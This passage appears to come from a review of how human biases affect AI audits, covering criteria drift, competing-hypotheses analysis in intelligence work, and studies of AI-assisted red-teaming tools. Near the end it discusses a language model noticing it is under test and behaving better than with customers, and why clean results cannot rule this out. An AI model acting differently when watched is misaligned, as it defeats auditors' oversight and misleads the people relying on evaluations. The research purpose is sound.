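A simple test on the same data removed most of the false findings, so a large part of the problem was that people trusted what they saw without testing it. The third method worked almost as well as collecting new data, but it required a record of what people had looked at, and few audit teams will use eye tracking to get one.

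The 60% figure may not apply to audits. Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Odds and Insights*, point out that participants had no reason to be cautious, since nobody had told them the consequences of a false report. They also cite an experiment by Battle and Heer, in which analysts answering specific questions were wrong at most 25% of the time.

Sarma and colleagues ran their own experiment, in which pay depended on accuracy. Participants saw 12, 16 or 20 charts at once, each showing the profits of 20 stores in one region, and decided which regions were profitable on average. People who saw only the individual stores as dots did worse than a statistical test with no correction for multiple comparisons. Those whose charts also showed the uncertainty in the average did better than the uncorrected test, but worse than a test with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

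An easy improvement to audit tools would be to show a confidence interval beside each percentage. In the sample sorted by product, clothing had two wrong deadlines in 50, and a table that shows only "4%" makes this look worse than the 2% for electronics. The 95% confidence interval for clothing runs from about 0.5% to 14%, and seeing that range would help the auditor avoid reading too much into the difference.

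Testing each finding on a new, independent sample is the safer remedy. *VizRec* (2018), which describes a system that recommends charts, notes that standard corrections assume someone chose the tests before seeing the data. Independent samples avoid this problem, but an analyst with a fixed dataset soon runs out of them. Auditors who can send the model new inputs can collect more. Their main effort goes into judging the outputs, which requires a consistent idea of what counts as wrong.

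### Standards that shift during labeling

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed nine practitioners using a tool to write automatic checks for a language model. The model had to pull names of people, companies and other things out of 100 tweets. The practitioners graded its outputs as good or bad so that the tool could choose checks that matched their grades.

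Five of the nine participants changed their standards as they graded, adding new criteria and reinterpreting old ones. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria partly by grading. For example, two participants had decided that every extracted item must be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require it only for most items. One of them also twice mentioned giving a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades.

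Drift in the auditor's judgment can create an apparent difference in the model's behavior. Suppose the retailer's assistant gives a vague deadline, such as "in about two weeks", in 30% of conversations, whatever the number of orders. The auditor reads 20 two-order conversations first and marks the six vague answers as errors. By the time the auditor reads the 20 one-order conversations, vague answers seem normal, and the auditor accepts all six. The auditor has recorded six errors in the first group and none in the second, a difference with a p-value of 0.02, even though the assistant gave six vague answers in each.

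If the auditor mixed the two groups while reading, the drift would spread evenly between them. The auditor could also grade each deadline without seeing the rest of the conversation, or regrade the early cases at the end. The "Not sure" label in AdaTest++ also helps, because it collects doubtful cases in one folder where the auditor can judge them together.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret drift. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether people who revise their criteria are learning what matters or just reacting to the outputs in front of them. The two practitioners who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realized it was too strict, or may have lowered their standard to match a mediocre model. By contrast, *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a scoring tool, Attune, built on the idea that people should derive criteria from outputs.

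Auditors can't write a complete standard for failures they haven't imagined, so when they look for such failures, they can't completely prevent their standards from drifting. Drift does the most damage during a test, so auditors can let their standards change while they explore and stop changing them before they compare groups.

### How well the remedies work

An obvious remedy for confirmation bias is to tell people to look for evidence on both sides. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* reports an experiment in which such instructions reduced a closely related bias from 50% to 27.5%. That is a large improvement, but more than half of the bias remained.

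Klayman and Ha describe a version of Wason's puzzle in which the experimenter called each set of numbers either "DAX" or "MED" instead of saying yes or no. People solved this version much more often, although they ran even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and ran positive tests on both. An auditor could similarly write a second hypothesis about when the assistant gets deadlines right, such as when the customer mentions only one order. Testing it means reading one-order conversations, which supplies the missing comparison without requiring the auditor to plan a negative test.

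Recording expectations before seeing the data also helps somewhat. In *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023) showed people charts of two quantities, such as programmers' income and free time, and asked what the true relationship was. Some charts showed misleading samples. People who first drew the relationship they expected made 21% more correct inferences and 12% fewer false discoveries. In a second experiment, highlighting evidence against a person's expectation had no significant further benefit.

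These gains may not carry over fully to audits. Koonchanok and colleagues chose questions that draw on common knowledge and checked what 40 other people believed about them, so participants' expectations were often a useful guide. An auditor's expectations are less reliable when nobody has anticipated the failure, and relying on them could lead the auditor to dismiss a real but surprising pattern as noise.

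Some scientists go further and preregister their studies, which means publishing their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data. Hullman and Gelman (2021), in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*, doubt that anyone can separate exploring from testing so neatly, because even a casual look at a chart involves comparing it with some expectation. They also cite the criticism that preregistration can't fix a test that fits the theory poorly. The retailer's auditor could preregister a comparison of long two-order messages with short one-order messages, follow the plan exactly, and still not learn whether length or the number of orders was responsible.

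A fixed hypothesis can also stop people from noticing other things. The personal site Infovore quotes a study in which 33 students analyzed data on people's daily steps and body mass index. Plotting the two against each other revealed a picture of a gorilla waving. The odds of finding it were nearly five times as high for students without a specific hypothesis as for those with one. The sample was small, so the true effect could be much weaker, but the result is a reason to explore before writing down a hypothesis. The retailer has only 200 conversations with two orders, and an auditor who reads 20 of them while exploring still has 180 left for the test.

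## What experiments on intelligence analysts show about correcting bias

The retailer's auditor can save some conversations for a later test, but an intelligence analyst who suspects that a foreign army is about to attack usually has to judge this from the reports that have already come in.

In other ways, the jobs of analysts and auditors are alike. Both have more material than they can read, and several explanations may fit it. Davis (1999), in *Improving Intelligence Analysis at CIA*, describes analysts' problems as typically involving "ambiguous information, multiple players, and fluid circumstances". Analysts may wait years to learn whether a judgment was right, and an auditor who misses a failure may never find out.

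Intelligence agencies have spent decades trying to correct their analysts' biases. After the September 2001 attacks and the 2003 invasion of Iraq exposed serious intelligence failures, US law required analysts to use structured techniques, which are step-by-step methods for weighing evidence. Researchers have since tested the best-known technique on working analysts.

### Heuer's account of how analysts go wrong

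That technique comes from Richards Heuer. *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (Niemoczynski, 2025) describes his work as still widely influential. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. Its central idea is that people interpret evidence through mental models, or expectations about how things usually work. These resemble the frames in Klein's data/frame theory.

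Mental models form quickly and change slowly. Heuer illustrates this with an experiment in which people watched a blurred picture gradually come into focus. The blurrier the picture was at the start, the clearer it had to become before people could recognize it, apparently because their early guesses interfered. An auditor who starts guessing after two odd conversations may have the same difficulty.

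Heuer also warns that a vivid personal story can outweigh dull statistics that are better evidence. An auditor might give one shocking reply more weight than a table of 5,000 refund deadlines. More information doesn't necessarily help either. In another experiment Heuer describes, experienced horse-race handicappers predicted results from 5, 10, 20 and then 40 pieces of information. Their average accuracy stayed the same, but their confidence kept rising.

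Other researchers had measured these effects, mostly in people who were not analysts. Heuer explains in his preface that he selected experiments from the psychological literature and interpreted them for intelligence work. He argued that the same effects cause intelligence failures and that a written procedure can prevent them.

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes a 1989 experiment in which Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner gave pairs of US Army analysts a battlefield scenario and asked which of three routes the enemy would take. The analysts then received 45 reports in three rounds, with equal support for the two most likely routes. Whichever route they had chosen first, their confidence in it was generally high and tended to grow. They usually recognized when reports contradicted their choice, but gave those reports less weight and sometimes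 dismissed them as enemy deception.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses, step by step

Heuer's remedy was analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which scores each piece of evidence against several rival explanations. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, list the eight steps as a British intelligence organization taught them:

1. List all the possible explanations, which should exclude one another.
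2. List the relevant evidence, including the absence of anything an explanation would lead you to expect.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. Work across each row, marking the evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation, or as not applicable.
4. Delete rows that don't help to tell the explanations apart, and consider whether any explanation is missing.
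5. Count the inconsistent marks in each column. The explanation with the fewest is tentatively the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few important pieces of evidence were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely each explanation is and why you rejected the others.
8. List future observations that would support or undermine the conclusion.

Working across the rows is meant to stop analysts from just collecting support for a favorite explanation. They have to ask whether each piece of evidence would fit the other explanations equally well, whereas reading down a column only involves checking the evidence against one explanation.

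Suppose the retailer's auditor has four conversations as evidence and suspects one of three causes for the wrong deadlines: two orders, long conversations or sale items. In the matrix, C means consistent and I means inconsistent.

| Conversation | Deadline | Two orders | Length | Sale items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, two orders, sale item | Wrong | C | C | C |
| Short, two orders, full price | Wrong | C | I | I |
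| Short, two orders, full price | Right | I | C | C |
| Short, two orders, sale item | Right | I | C | I |
| **Inconsistent marks** | | **2** | **1** | **2** |

The long conversation fits all three explanations, so it doesn't help the auditor choose between them, and the auditor removes it at step 4. The wrong deadline in a short, full-price conversation fits only the two-orders explanation. The right deadline in a similar conversation counts against only that explanation. The right deadline on a sale item counts against the two-orders and sale-item explanations, but not the length explanation.

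Length has the fewest inconsistent marks, so an auditor who follows ACH will tentatively conclude that long conversations cause the errors.

### What counting inconsistencies leaves out

That conclusion is wrong because some inconsistent marks are stronger evidence than others. Suppose that, under each explanation, the assistant errs in 40% of conversations with the relevant feature and in 1% of all others. The auditor can then calculate how probable each observation is under each explanation.

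| Conversation | Deadline | If two orders matter | If length matters | If sale items matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, two orders, sale item | Wrong | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Short, two orders, full price | Wrong | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Short, two orders, full price | Right | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Short, two orders, sale item | Right | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| **All four (product)** | | **0.0576** | **0.0039** | **0.0024** |

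A likelihood ratio compares how probable an observation is under two explanations. The wrong deadline in a short, full-price conversation is 0.40/0.01, or 40 times, as probable if orders matter as if length does. Each right deadline favors length, but only by 0.99/0.60, or 1.65 times. Together they give

40 / (1.65 × 1.65) ≈ 14.7

so the evidence favors two orders over length by almost 15 to 1. ACH puts length first because it counts one near-impossibility as less serious than two mild surprises.

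ACH allows a double mark for highly inconsistent evidence. Double-marking the wrong deadline in the short, full-price conversation would give the length hypothesis two points, only tying it with the two-orders hypothesis. ACH also lets analysts adjust for a source's credibility, but all four conversations come from the same reliable records.

Alternatively, the auditor could decide that a correct deadline isn't inconsistent with a flaw that appears 40% of the time. Two orders would then have no inconsistent marks and would rank highest. But the ranking would then depend on what the auditor counts as inconsistent, and Dhami and colleagues object that ACH gives no criteria for deciding this.

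They also note that a UK Ministry of Defence handbook changes the method by having analysts score how likely each piece of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, and then add up the scores. This is closer to using likelihoods, but adding them is still a mistake. The probabilities in the table add up to 2.39 for length and 2.00 for two orders, so length would still come first.

ACH also has no step for considering how plausible each explanation was at the start. If previous audits gave the auditor good reason to think length was 20 times as likely as two orders, evidence favoring two orders by 15 to 1 would still leave length slightly ahead. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, accounts for this by multiplying the starting odds by the likelihood ratio.

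### Sixty clues about an explosion

A method with formal flaws could still help people who would do worse without it. The book's chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH), calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". But in 2004 Cheikes and colleagues found only one experiment that tested its effectiveness, by Robert Folker of the US Air Force. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) said Folker's work showed a significant advantage for ACH, while Cheikes and colleagues called the results mixed because ACH helped analysts solve one problem but not another.

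Cheikes and colleagues ran a larger test, which Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) later published in a journal. They recruited 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. Participants investigated the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS *Iowa*. They had to decide whether the cause was a crewman ramming the powder in too hard, a spark from friction, or sabotage by the gun captain.

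The researchers presented the 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds, arranged so that the first two rounds favored the ramming accident and sabotage, while the full set favored friction. Twelve people learned ACH from a tutorial and filled in a matrix as they read. The other twelve read the evidence without a matrix and rated it only at the end. After each round, everyone divided 100 points among the three explanations.

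The more confident participants were in an explanation, the more they tended to rate the next batch of evidence as supporting it, which would not happen if they judged evidence fairly. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, but the difference was not significant. Participants treated supporting evidence as opposing evidence, or the reverse, in only 14 of 984 ratings. They mostly gave extra weight to evidence for explanations they already favored, much as the Army analysts had.

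The results depended on experience:

| Participants | Correlation without ACH | Correlation with ACH |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis experience | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Analysis experience | 0.18 | 0.30 |

ACH greatly reduced bias in people without experience but made no significant difference to experienced analysts, who were less biased to begin with. The large improvement comes from comparing seven people with five, and the significance test treated each person's nine results as if they were independent. The result is therefore only weak evidence that new auditors have more to gain from an ACH matrix than experienced ones.

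ACH also did not significantly help people abandon their first impressions. After seeing all 60 pieces of evidence, both groups still gave the ramming accident the most points on average. That may not have been an error, since participants disagreed with the researchers about how strong some of the evidence was.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Nobody knows for certain what destroyed the turret, so the *Iowa* study couldn't measure accuracy. Dhami and colleagues used an invented problem with a calculable answer. They recruited 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, and randomly chose half to receive half a day of ACH training before attempting the problem.

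The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 features, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. They also knew which of the features the man had. If the features are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem gives a 46% chance that he is a Conda, 31% a Dengo, 15% a Bango and 8% an Acanda.

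| Share of analysts who | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Considered how well evidence separated the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% |
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |

(The last two figures for the group without ACH leave out analysts whose answers the researchers could not assess.)

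ACH made analysts more thorough but no more accurate. One likely reason is that few of them used the tribes' sizes. The Conda make up 30% of the population and the Acanda only 5%. Someone who weighed all 12 features perfectly but ignored those figures would choose the Acanda, who are the least likely once size is counted.

Counting inconsistencies doesn't single out one tribe either. If an analyst marks a feature as inconsistent with a tribe whenever the man's answer has less than a 50% chance in that tribe, the Acanda, Bango and Conda tie with five inconsistencies each. The Dengo, who are second most likely, come last with seven. In practice, 80% of the ACH group ranked at least two tribes equally, compared with 19% of the others.

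The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe on a separate questionnaire. The four probabilities should add up to 100%, but their total averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. Individual answers were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without. Both differences could be due to chance, but neither suggests that ACH helped.

ACH did make analysts considerably better at judging how useful each feature was. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for analysts who didn't use ACH. But ACH users who judged usefulness better were not noticeably more accurate about the tribes. This fits the weakness in the refund matrix, where the auditor can see which observations matter but then disregard this by counting them all equally.

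Correcting the analysts' answers with arithmetic worked better than training them. The researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to total 100%, which cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, and averaging the answers of two or three achieved most of that gain.

Some of this improvement is less impressive than it looks, because adjusting random numbers in the same way reduces their error by about the same proportion, from 33 points to 21, and averaging them helps as well. More usefully, averaging real analysts' answers put the tribes in a more accurate order, which averaging random answers did not do. A team of auditors could copy this with little effort by having each person write down probabilities for the rival explanations before discussing them.

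### Recent trials and training games

Other tests of ACH have mostly been disappointing. In one, the version that the UK's Cabinet Office taught to intelligence analysts did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the effects of the order in which people receive information (serial position effects).

*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) tested ACH on 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany. Participants were told that the defense, the accuser's side or the court had hired them, and then assessed the credibility of an allegation of child sexual abuse. Those working for the defense put more emphasis on evidence against the allegation than those working for the accuser, and ACH didn't significantly change this. However, the comparison group followed standard German practice, which already requires experts to consider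 alternative explanations, so the trial shows only that ACH's matrix added little to that practice.

*What happened and what proves you wrong?* (Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler instruction on 293 current and future German police officers. The officers read about a real murder for which a Dutch court had convicted an innocent man. They then received new evidence that he could hardly have reached the scene in time. Some had to list ways the evidence supported their earlier answer, and others had to list ways it contradicted that answer.

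The instruction had no effect on how guilty the officers thought the man was. But officers who had looked for contradictions proposed more investigative steps that could prove their own theory wrong. The guilt ratings may have contained little bias to correct, because people in a pilot study had not found the man clearly more suspicious than some unknown person. The change in proposed steps is more relevant to auditors, who can carry out such steps within minutes.

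Training that gives people feedback on their own mistakes looks more promising. Dhami and colleagues describe a video game that Morewedge and colleagues tested in 2015. The game measured players' confirmation bias, explained the bias with examples, and let players practice with personal feedback. A single session reduced the bias immediately, and the effect lasted at least two months.

Whether such training carries over to real work is less certain. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* cites research by Sellier and colleagues in which the benefits reached real-world situations, but *The debiasing paradox* cites a systematic review that found limited transfer. Auditors could get similar feedback by practicing on models with planted flaws, like those in *AuditBench*, because someone could tell them afterwards what they had missed. This practice would be closer to their real work than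 a general game about bias.

### Realistic tasks and proper training

Defenders of ACH object that real intelligence problems never come with exact percentages and a complete list of suspects. Dhami and colleagues accept that their task was simpler than real problems, but see no reason why a method that failed on an easy problem should succeed on a harder one.

That reply is only partly convincing. A matrix might help most when people would otherwise overlook an explanation or lose track of hundreds of documents. But the tribe problem stated all four explanations, and nearly everyone in both groups listed them. The *Iowa* study also provided its three explanations in advance. So neither experiment could show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss, and thinking of those may be the hardest part of an audit.

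Defenders can also say these analysts didn't really use ACH, since only 5 of the 25 in the trained group followed its central rule of counting only inconsistent evidence. Another 19 added up evidence on both sides. Better training might change that, but Dhami and colleagues mention army intelligence officers who resisted using ACH even after training and repeated reminders. Analysts may have good reason to resist a rule that excludes supporting evidence. An auditor who follows that rule exactly also gets the wrong answer from the refund matrix.

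Another argument for ACH is that the matrix leaves a record others can check. In an audit, a colleague may need to know why someone dismissed an explanation. But the record is useful only if it reflects what the person thought, and in the tribe experiment, over a third of ACH users reached a conclusion that didn't match their final matrix.

### What auditors can take from this

There is some reason to expect auditors to share analysts' biases. *Predicting Serial Position Effects* combines earlier experiments and finds no compelling evidence that these biases affect intelligence work differently from other analysis. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, by a researcher who worked on a US program about analysts' biases, argues that experiments understate the problem because bias enters at several stages of thought and compounds. For example, an auditor might read the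 wrong conversations, sort them by the wrong feature and then test the wrong hypothesis. The experiments above did not measure such a chain.

Because auditors can run new tests, the retailer's auditor can send the assistant ten short messages about two full-price orders instead of arguing about how to weigh four conversations. If the number of orders matters, the assistant has a 99% chance of giving at least one wrong deadline. If only length or sale items matter, the chance is about 10%. Four wrong deadlines in ten would favor the two-order explanation over length by more than 100,000 to 1, so small errors in the auditor's estimates would hardly affect the conclusion.

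The most useful part of ACH for auditors is therefore the habit of asking what each explanation predicts before choosing a test, as in the earlier comparison of orders with length. If auditors have to combine old evidence, they should multiply likelihoods and include the starting odds, which they can do in a simple spreadsheet.

New tests are less informative if the model behaves differently when someone is watching. Intelligence analysts face opponents who hide things, and a language model may likewise notice signs that it is being tested and behave better than it does with customers. Suppose an auditor is trying to determine whether a model is safe or misbehaves only outside tests. A clean test result is equally probable either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a thousand clean results wouldn't help the auditor decide. Records of ordinary use can distinguish between the two explanations,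 provided the model can't tell that anyone will read them.

Suspecting deception can also help people hold on to a favorite theory. The Army analysts sometimes dismissed reports that contradicted their theory as enemy tricks, and in the experiment on the Cabinet Office's version of ACH, possible deception influenced judgments of credibility more than anything else. An auditor convinced that a model is dangerous could explain away every clean result by saying the model had detected the test.

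Dhami and colleagues recommend that people imagine how they would have reacted if the same evidence had pointed the other way. In a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston, people asked to do this became less likely to discount evidence they disliked. The technique could help an auditor who is about to reject a clean result as unrealistic, because they can ask whether they would have called the same test unrealistic if the model had failed it.

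## How interfaces and AI assistants change what auditors find

ACH depends on people following a procedure, and most of the analysts who learned it ignored its central rule. A team can instead build good practices into auditors' tools. If the retailer's software showed a one-order conversation beside every two-order conversation, the auditor would see the missing comparison without having to remember to look for it.

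A new tool may help auditors find more failures, lead them to different failures, or make them rely less on their own judgment. Suppose the retailer's auditor gets an AI assistant that flags suspicious replies, and starts reporting seven failures a day instead of two. The auditor may be finding more wrong deadlines, noticing rude replies while leaving replies with wrong deadlines unread, or approving false alarms. To tell these apart, researchers have to compare the kinds of failure that auditors report. They also need someone who doesn't know which tool an auditor used to check whether each failure is real.

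### Masking photographs and filtering captions

*Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (Mohammadzadeh, Françoise and colleagues, 2026) asked 60 non-experts to look for gender bias in a model that writes captions for photographs. Each person used one of three interfaces. The baseline followed the stages that Cabrera and colleagues had proposed, from interpreting captions to collecting evidence for a hypothesis. The second interface added a tool for covering part of a photograph to see how the caption changed, and the third added a tool for filtering captions by the words in them.

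People with the masking tool ran detailed tests of visual cues and context, while people with the filtering tool noticed broader differences in how the captions described men and women. Everyone worked from the same 80 photographs, according to CHI 2026 map's *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, a review that quotes the full paper. Since the differences can't come from some people having more revealing photographs, the study is good evidence that tools change which failures people find.

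An invented example shows why the two tools lead to different findings. Suppose the photographs show 40 women and 40 men, and the captions mention a smile for 12 of the women and three of the men. Each caption may be accurate, so masking parts of one photograph would give an auditor no reason for suspicion. Filtering the captions for "smiling" would show the difference but not its cause. More of the women may be smiling, or the model may be more likely to mention a smile when it detects long hair. An auditor could test the second idea by covering the hair, just as the retailer's auditor could delete the second order from a message and send it again.

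Filtering helps auditors notice and organize, and masking helps them test. An auditor with only the masking tool may never notice a difference worth testing, while one with only the filtering tool may blame the wrong cause. Nobody had both tools, so the study can't show whether people would combine them or spend all their time on one.

Mohammadzadeh reports in *Construction of Model Behavior by Novices through Interaction with Machine Learning* that the tools also influenced how people became confident in their interpretations. This is a reason for caution, because a tool can make people more confident in an interpretation without making it correct.

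The researchers had chosen photographs that would bring out gender bias in occupations, and they told people what to look for. An auditor searching for failures that no one has specified in advance has neither advantage. The analysis also focused on what people reported at the end. Someone with the masking tool who didn't report a difference in language may have missed it, or may have seen it and thought it less important.

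### Suggestions for what to check next

Masking and filtering help with ideas the auditor already has. *Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), a tool for auditing image generators, also proposes new ones. The auditor types a prompt such as "A cinematic photo of a doctor", and Vipera generates a set of images and draws a scene graph, a tree diagram of the things in them. The auditor can then add a criterion to the tree, such as the doctor's gender. A language model labels every image by that criterion, and the tree shows a bar chart of the results.

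Vipera also uses a language model to point out differences between images and suggest new criteria, such as whether each doctor wears a stethoscope. It suggests new prompts too, such as replacing "doctor" with "nurse". If the auditor accepts a new prompt, Vipera applies the existing criteria to the new images and shows both sets of results together. This gives auditors the kind of comparison that some AdaTest++ users left out.

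Vipera builds its first scene graph from four randomly chosen images. It lists what they contain and keeps at most five of the detailed items. If something unusual appears in 10% of images, the chance that at least one of the four includes it is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%, and even then Vipera may drop it from the list. Auditors can add any item, and Huang and colleagues intended the first scene graph only as a starting point. But auditors have a stronger cue to investigate an item already in the graph than one they have to think of themselves.

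Huang and colleagues tested Vipera on 20 students and four experienced auditors. Each person audited the image generator Stable Diffusion XL with three versions of the tool, spending 15 minutes on each. Everyone began with a plain version and finished with the full one. In between, half used a version with only the scene graph, and half used one with only the AI suggestions. Participants could bookmark charts and images, and the researchers treated the number of bookmarks as a rough count of insights.

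| Version | When people used it | Criteria written by AI | Prompts written by AI | Bookmarks per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | First | None | None | 1.2 |
| Scene graph only | Second (half of the people) | None | None | 1.2 |
| AI suggestions only | Second (the other half) | 87% | 62% | 0.9 |
| Both | Last | 78% | 51% | 0.8 |

People tried more prompts, images and criteria when they had AI suggestions, but made fewer bookmarks. This is hard to interpret because everyone used the versions in the same order. By the last session, participants had more practice, and they had studied the same image generator for half an hour, so they had probably already found the obvious problems. Huang and colleagues kept the order fixed because they feared that people who saw the full version first would judge the plain one by what it lacked.

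Comparing the two middle versions avoids most of this problem, because each group used its middle version second. People with AI suggestions found the work much less mentally demanding than with the plain version, while people with the scene graph found it slightly more demanding, if anything. The suggestions group also made fewer bookmarks per prompt. With only 12 people in each group, this is weak evidence, but it fits foraging theory's prediction that people who can move on more easily will examine each patch less thoroughly.

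Some people did find different things with the added features. One participant's first report covered image quality and racial diversity. With the scene graph, the same person noticed that the picnic blankets varied little in color, and with the AI suggestions, that every image showed its subject from the front. But one experienced auditor valued having started with the plain version. Had the AI version come first, the auditor said, "I would probably just rely on AI guidance without noticing the insights" that come from looking at the images.

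The language model also made labeling mistakes. Many participants noticed them, but only about half tried to correct them, and many trusted wrong results. Suppose all 30 doctors in a set of images are men, and the language model labels gender correctly 90% of the time. The chart will show about three women, and an auditor who trusts it will report that women are rare when there are none.

### Seventy-one students and a shopping assistant

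Park and colleagues gave auditors AI help at more steps. They adapted the *WeAudit* workflow, in which people explore a model, reflect on its outputs and report problems, and added an AI agent at each step. The first agent suggests messages to send to the model. When the conversation ends, the second marks possible failures and rates how serious they are, and the third then drafts a report. The auditor can edit or reject anything the agents produce.

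The researchers recruited 71 students from one university course, most of whom had never done this kind of testing. Each student audited a shopping assistant that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 model, spending 12 minutes with AI help and 12 without. About half had the help first and the rest had it second, which balances the effects of practice better than Vipera's fixed order.

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
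|---|---|---|
| Messages sent by all students | 248 | 310 |
| Messages that counted as successes | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Students with at least one success | 9 | 32 |
| Attack strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories covered per student | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Kinds of failure tested for per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |

A message counted as a success if the student then concluded that the shopping assistant had failed. The AI help more than tripled the average success rate. Thirty students did better with it, six did worse, and 35 had no successes with or without it.

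The students also tried about a third more strategies, probably in part because they sent a quarter more messages. The suggestion agent also had instructions to use a different strategy for each of the three messages it offered at a time.

The number of kinds of failure did not rise significantly, and the tool's design may explain why. Students could ask for help deciding which kinds of failure to look for, but they normally chose for themselves, and the agent then suggested messages aimed at those kinds. So a student who never thought about privacy could get many different suggestions for testing safety and none for testing privacy. To widen the search for unlisted failures, a tool would need to prompt auditors to reconsider which kinds they target, as well as suggest new ways to test for them.

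Even without AI help, the class as a whole tried every strategy and tested for every kind of failure on the researchers' lists. AI help raised the number of students using the typical strategy from 10 to 21.5. That increase matters most to a company with only one or two auditors.

### What a success measures

Park and colleagues used a language model to read each student's notes and final report and extract the student's own conclusion about whether the shopping assistant had failed. They instructed the model not to judge the conversation itself and to count ambiguous notes as successes. They did not have experts check whether the assistant had really failed.

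The rise from 4.0% to 14.2% therefore shows that students reported failures more often, which could happen even if their messages were no better. Suppose students send 100 messages with help and 100 without, and the shopping assistant fails 12 times in each set. Without help, students notice four of the failures. With help, they notice ten and also accept four false alarms. Their success rate rises from 4% to 14%, although the assistant failed just as often. Noticing six more failures is a benefit, but the success rate doesn't distinguish these from the four false alarms.

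The results for messages students wrote themselves suggest something like this may have happened. These messages succeeded 12.9% of the time when AI help was available and 4.4% when it wasn't. Students may have learned from the suggestions how to write better messages, or the detector may have persuaded them to count more replies as failures. Suggested messages succeeded 19.1% of the time, but the difference from self-written ones was not significant.

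Park and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and recommend that experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help. Even then, the experiment could not show which agent caused a change, because students had either all of the agents or none.

### Why the detector and the successes disagree

The detector flagged 275 of the 310 exchanges with AI help (89%), but only 51 counted as successes. At least 224 of the flagged exchanges were therefore either false alarms or real failures that the students dismissed.

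This is more puzzling because the students recorded the same kind of failure as the detector on 264 of the 275 flagged exchanges (96%), yet mostly concluded that nothing had gone wrong. There were only 51 successes in total, so at least 213 of those 264 exchanges did not count as successes.

Students may have used the failure-type box to record what they were trying to provoke, whether or not it happened. The results from the condition without AI help are evidence for this explanation. Students there rated 35 exchanges as high or critical in severity, but only 11 counted as successes, so at least 24 had a serious rating without a success. That condition had no detector, so deference to it can't explain these ratings. Some students with AI help may also have left the detector's answer in the box while disagreeing with it in their notes, or noticed a minor flaw in a reply they considered acceptable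 overall.

The 96% figure is therefore poor evidence that the detector was accurate, and may overstate how much students deferred to it. The severity ratings are harder to dismiss. Students rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical with AI help, compared with 14% without it, and their rating matched the detector's on 81% of flagged exchanges. Students with AI help may have given higher ratings because they sent messages that led to worse replies, or because they accepted the detector's ratings.

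A detector that flags nearly everything also gives an auditor little guidance about where to look. If the students' conclusions were correct, 51 exchanges, or 16.5% of the total, contained a failure. Even if the detector had flagged all 51, only 18.5% of the 275 flagged exchanges would have contained a failure, which is hardly better than choosing exchanges at random. One student complained that the detector "wanted to over report".

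The detector could also have missed failures because it ran on the same family of models as the shopping assistant. If the assistant wrongly states that a charger works with a laptop, a detector with the same mistaken information will probably not flag the error. Practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed raised this concern about using one model to audit another.

The clearest sign of deference is that students submitted 150 of the 160 draft reports without changing a word. A good draft may need no edits, but one student admitted that with AI help, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". The drafts also repeated the detector's verdict, so a false alarm could reach the company in a well-written report that seemed to come from a person.

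### Suggestions as anchors

The students varied more in how they used the suggested messages. Thirty-three sent only suggested messages, 21 sent only their own, and 17 mixed the two. In a survey afterwards, 24 said the suggestions had helped them think of attacks they might not have imagined, while 10 considered their own messages more creative or effective.

Six students described anchoring, or staying close to the first examples they saw. One began writing messages "that followed a similar style" after using a few suggestions. Another wondered whether seeing examples early "might have constrained my thought process". The true number is probably higher, since the survey didn't ask about anchoring directly and people don't always notice it in themselves. Several of Vipera's users found that its suggestions became repetitive over time.

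But similar inputs aren't always a sign of anchoring. Most of Vipera's users kept their prompts alike so they could compare the results, as a careful auditor should when testing a hypothesis. Similarity does more harm during exploration, when the auditor doesn't yet know which differences matter.

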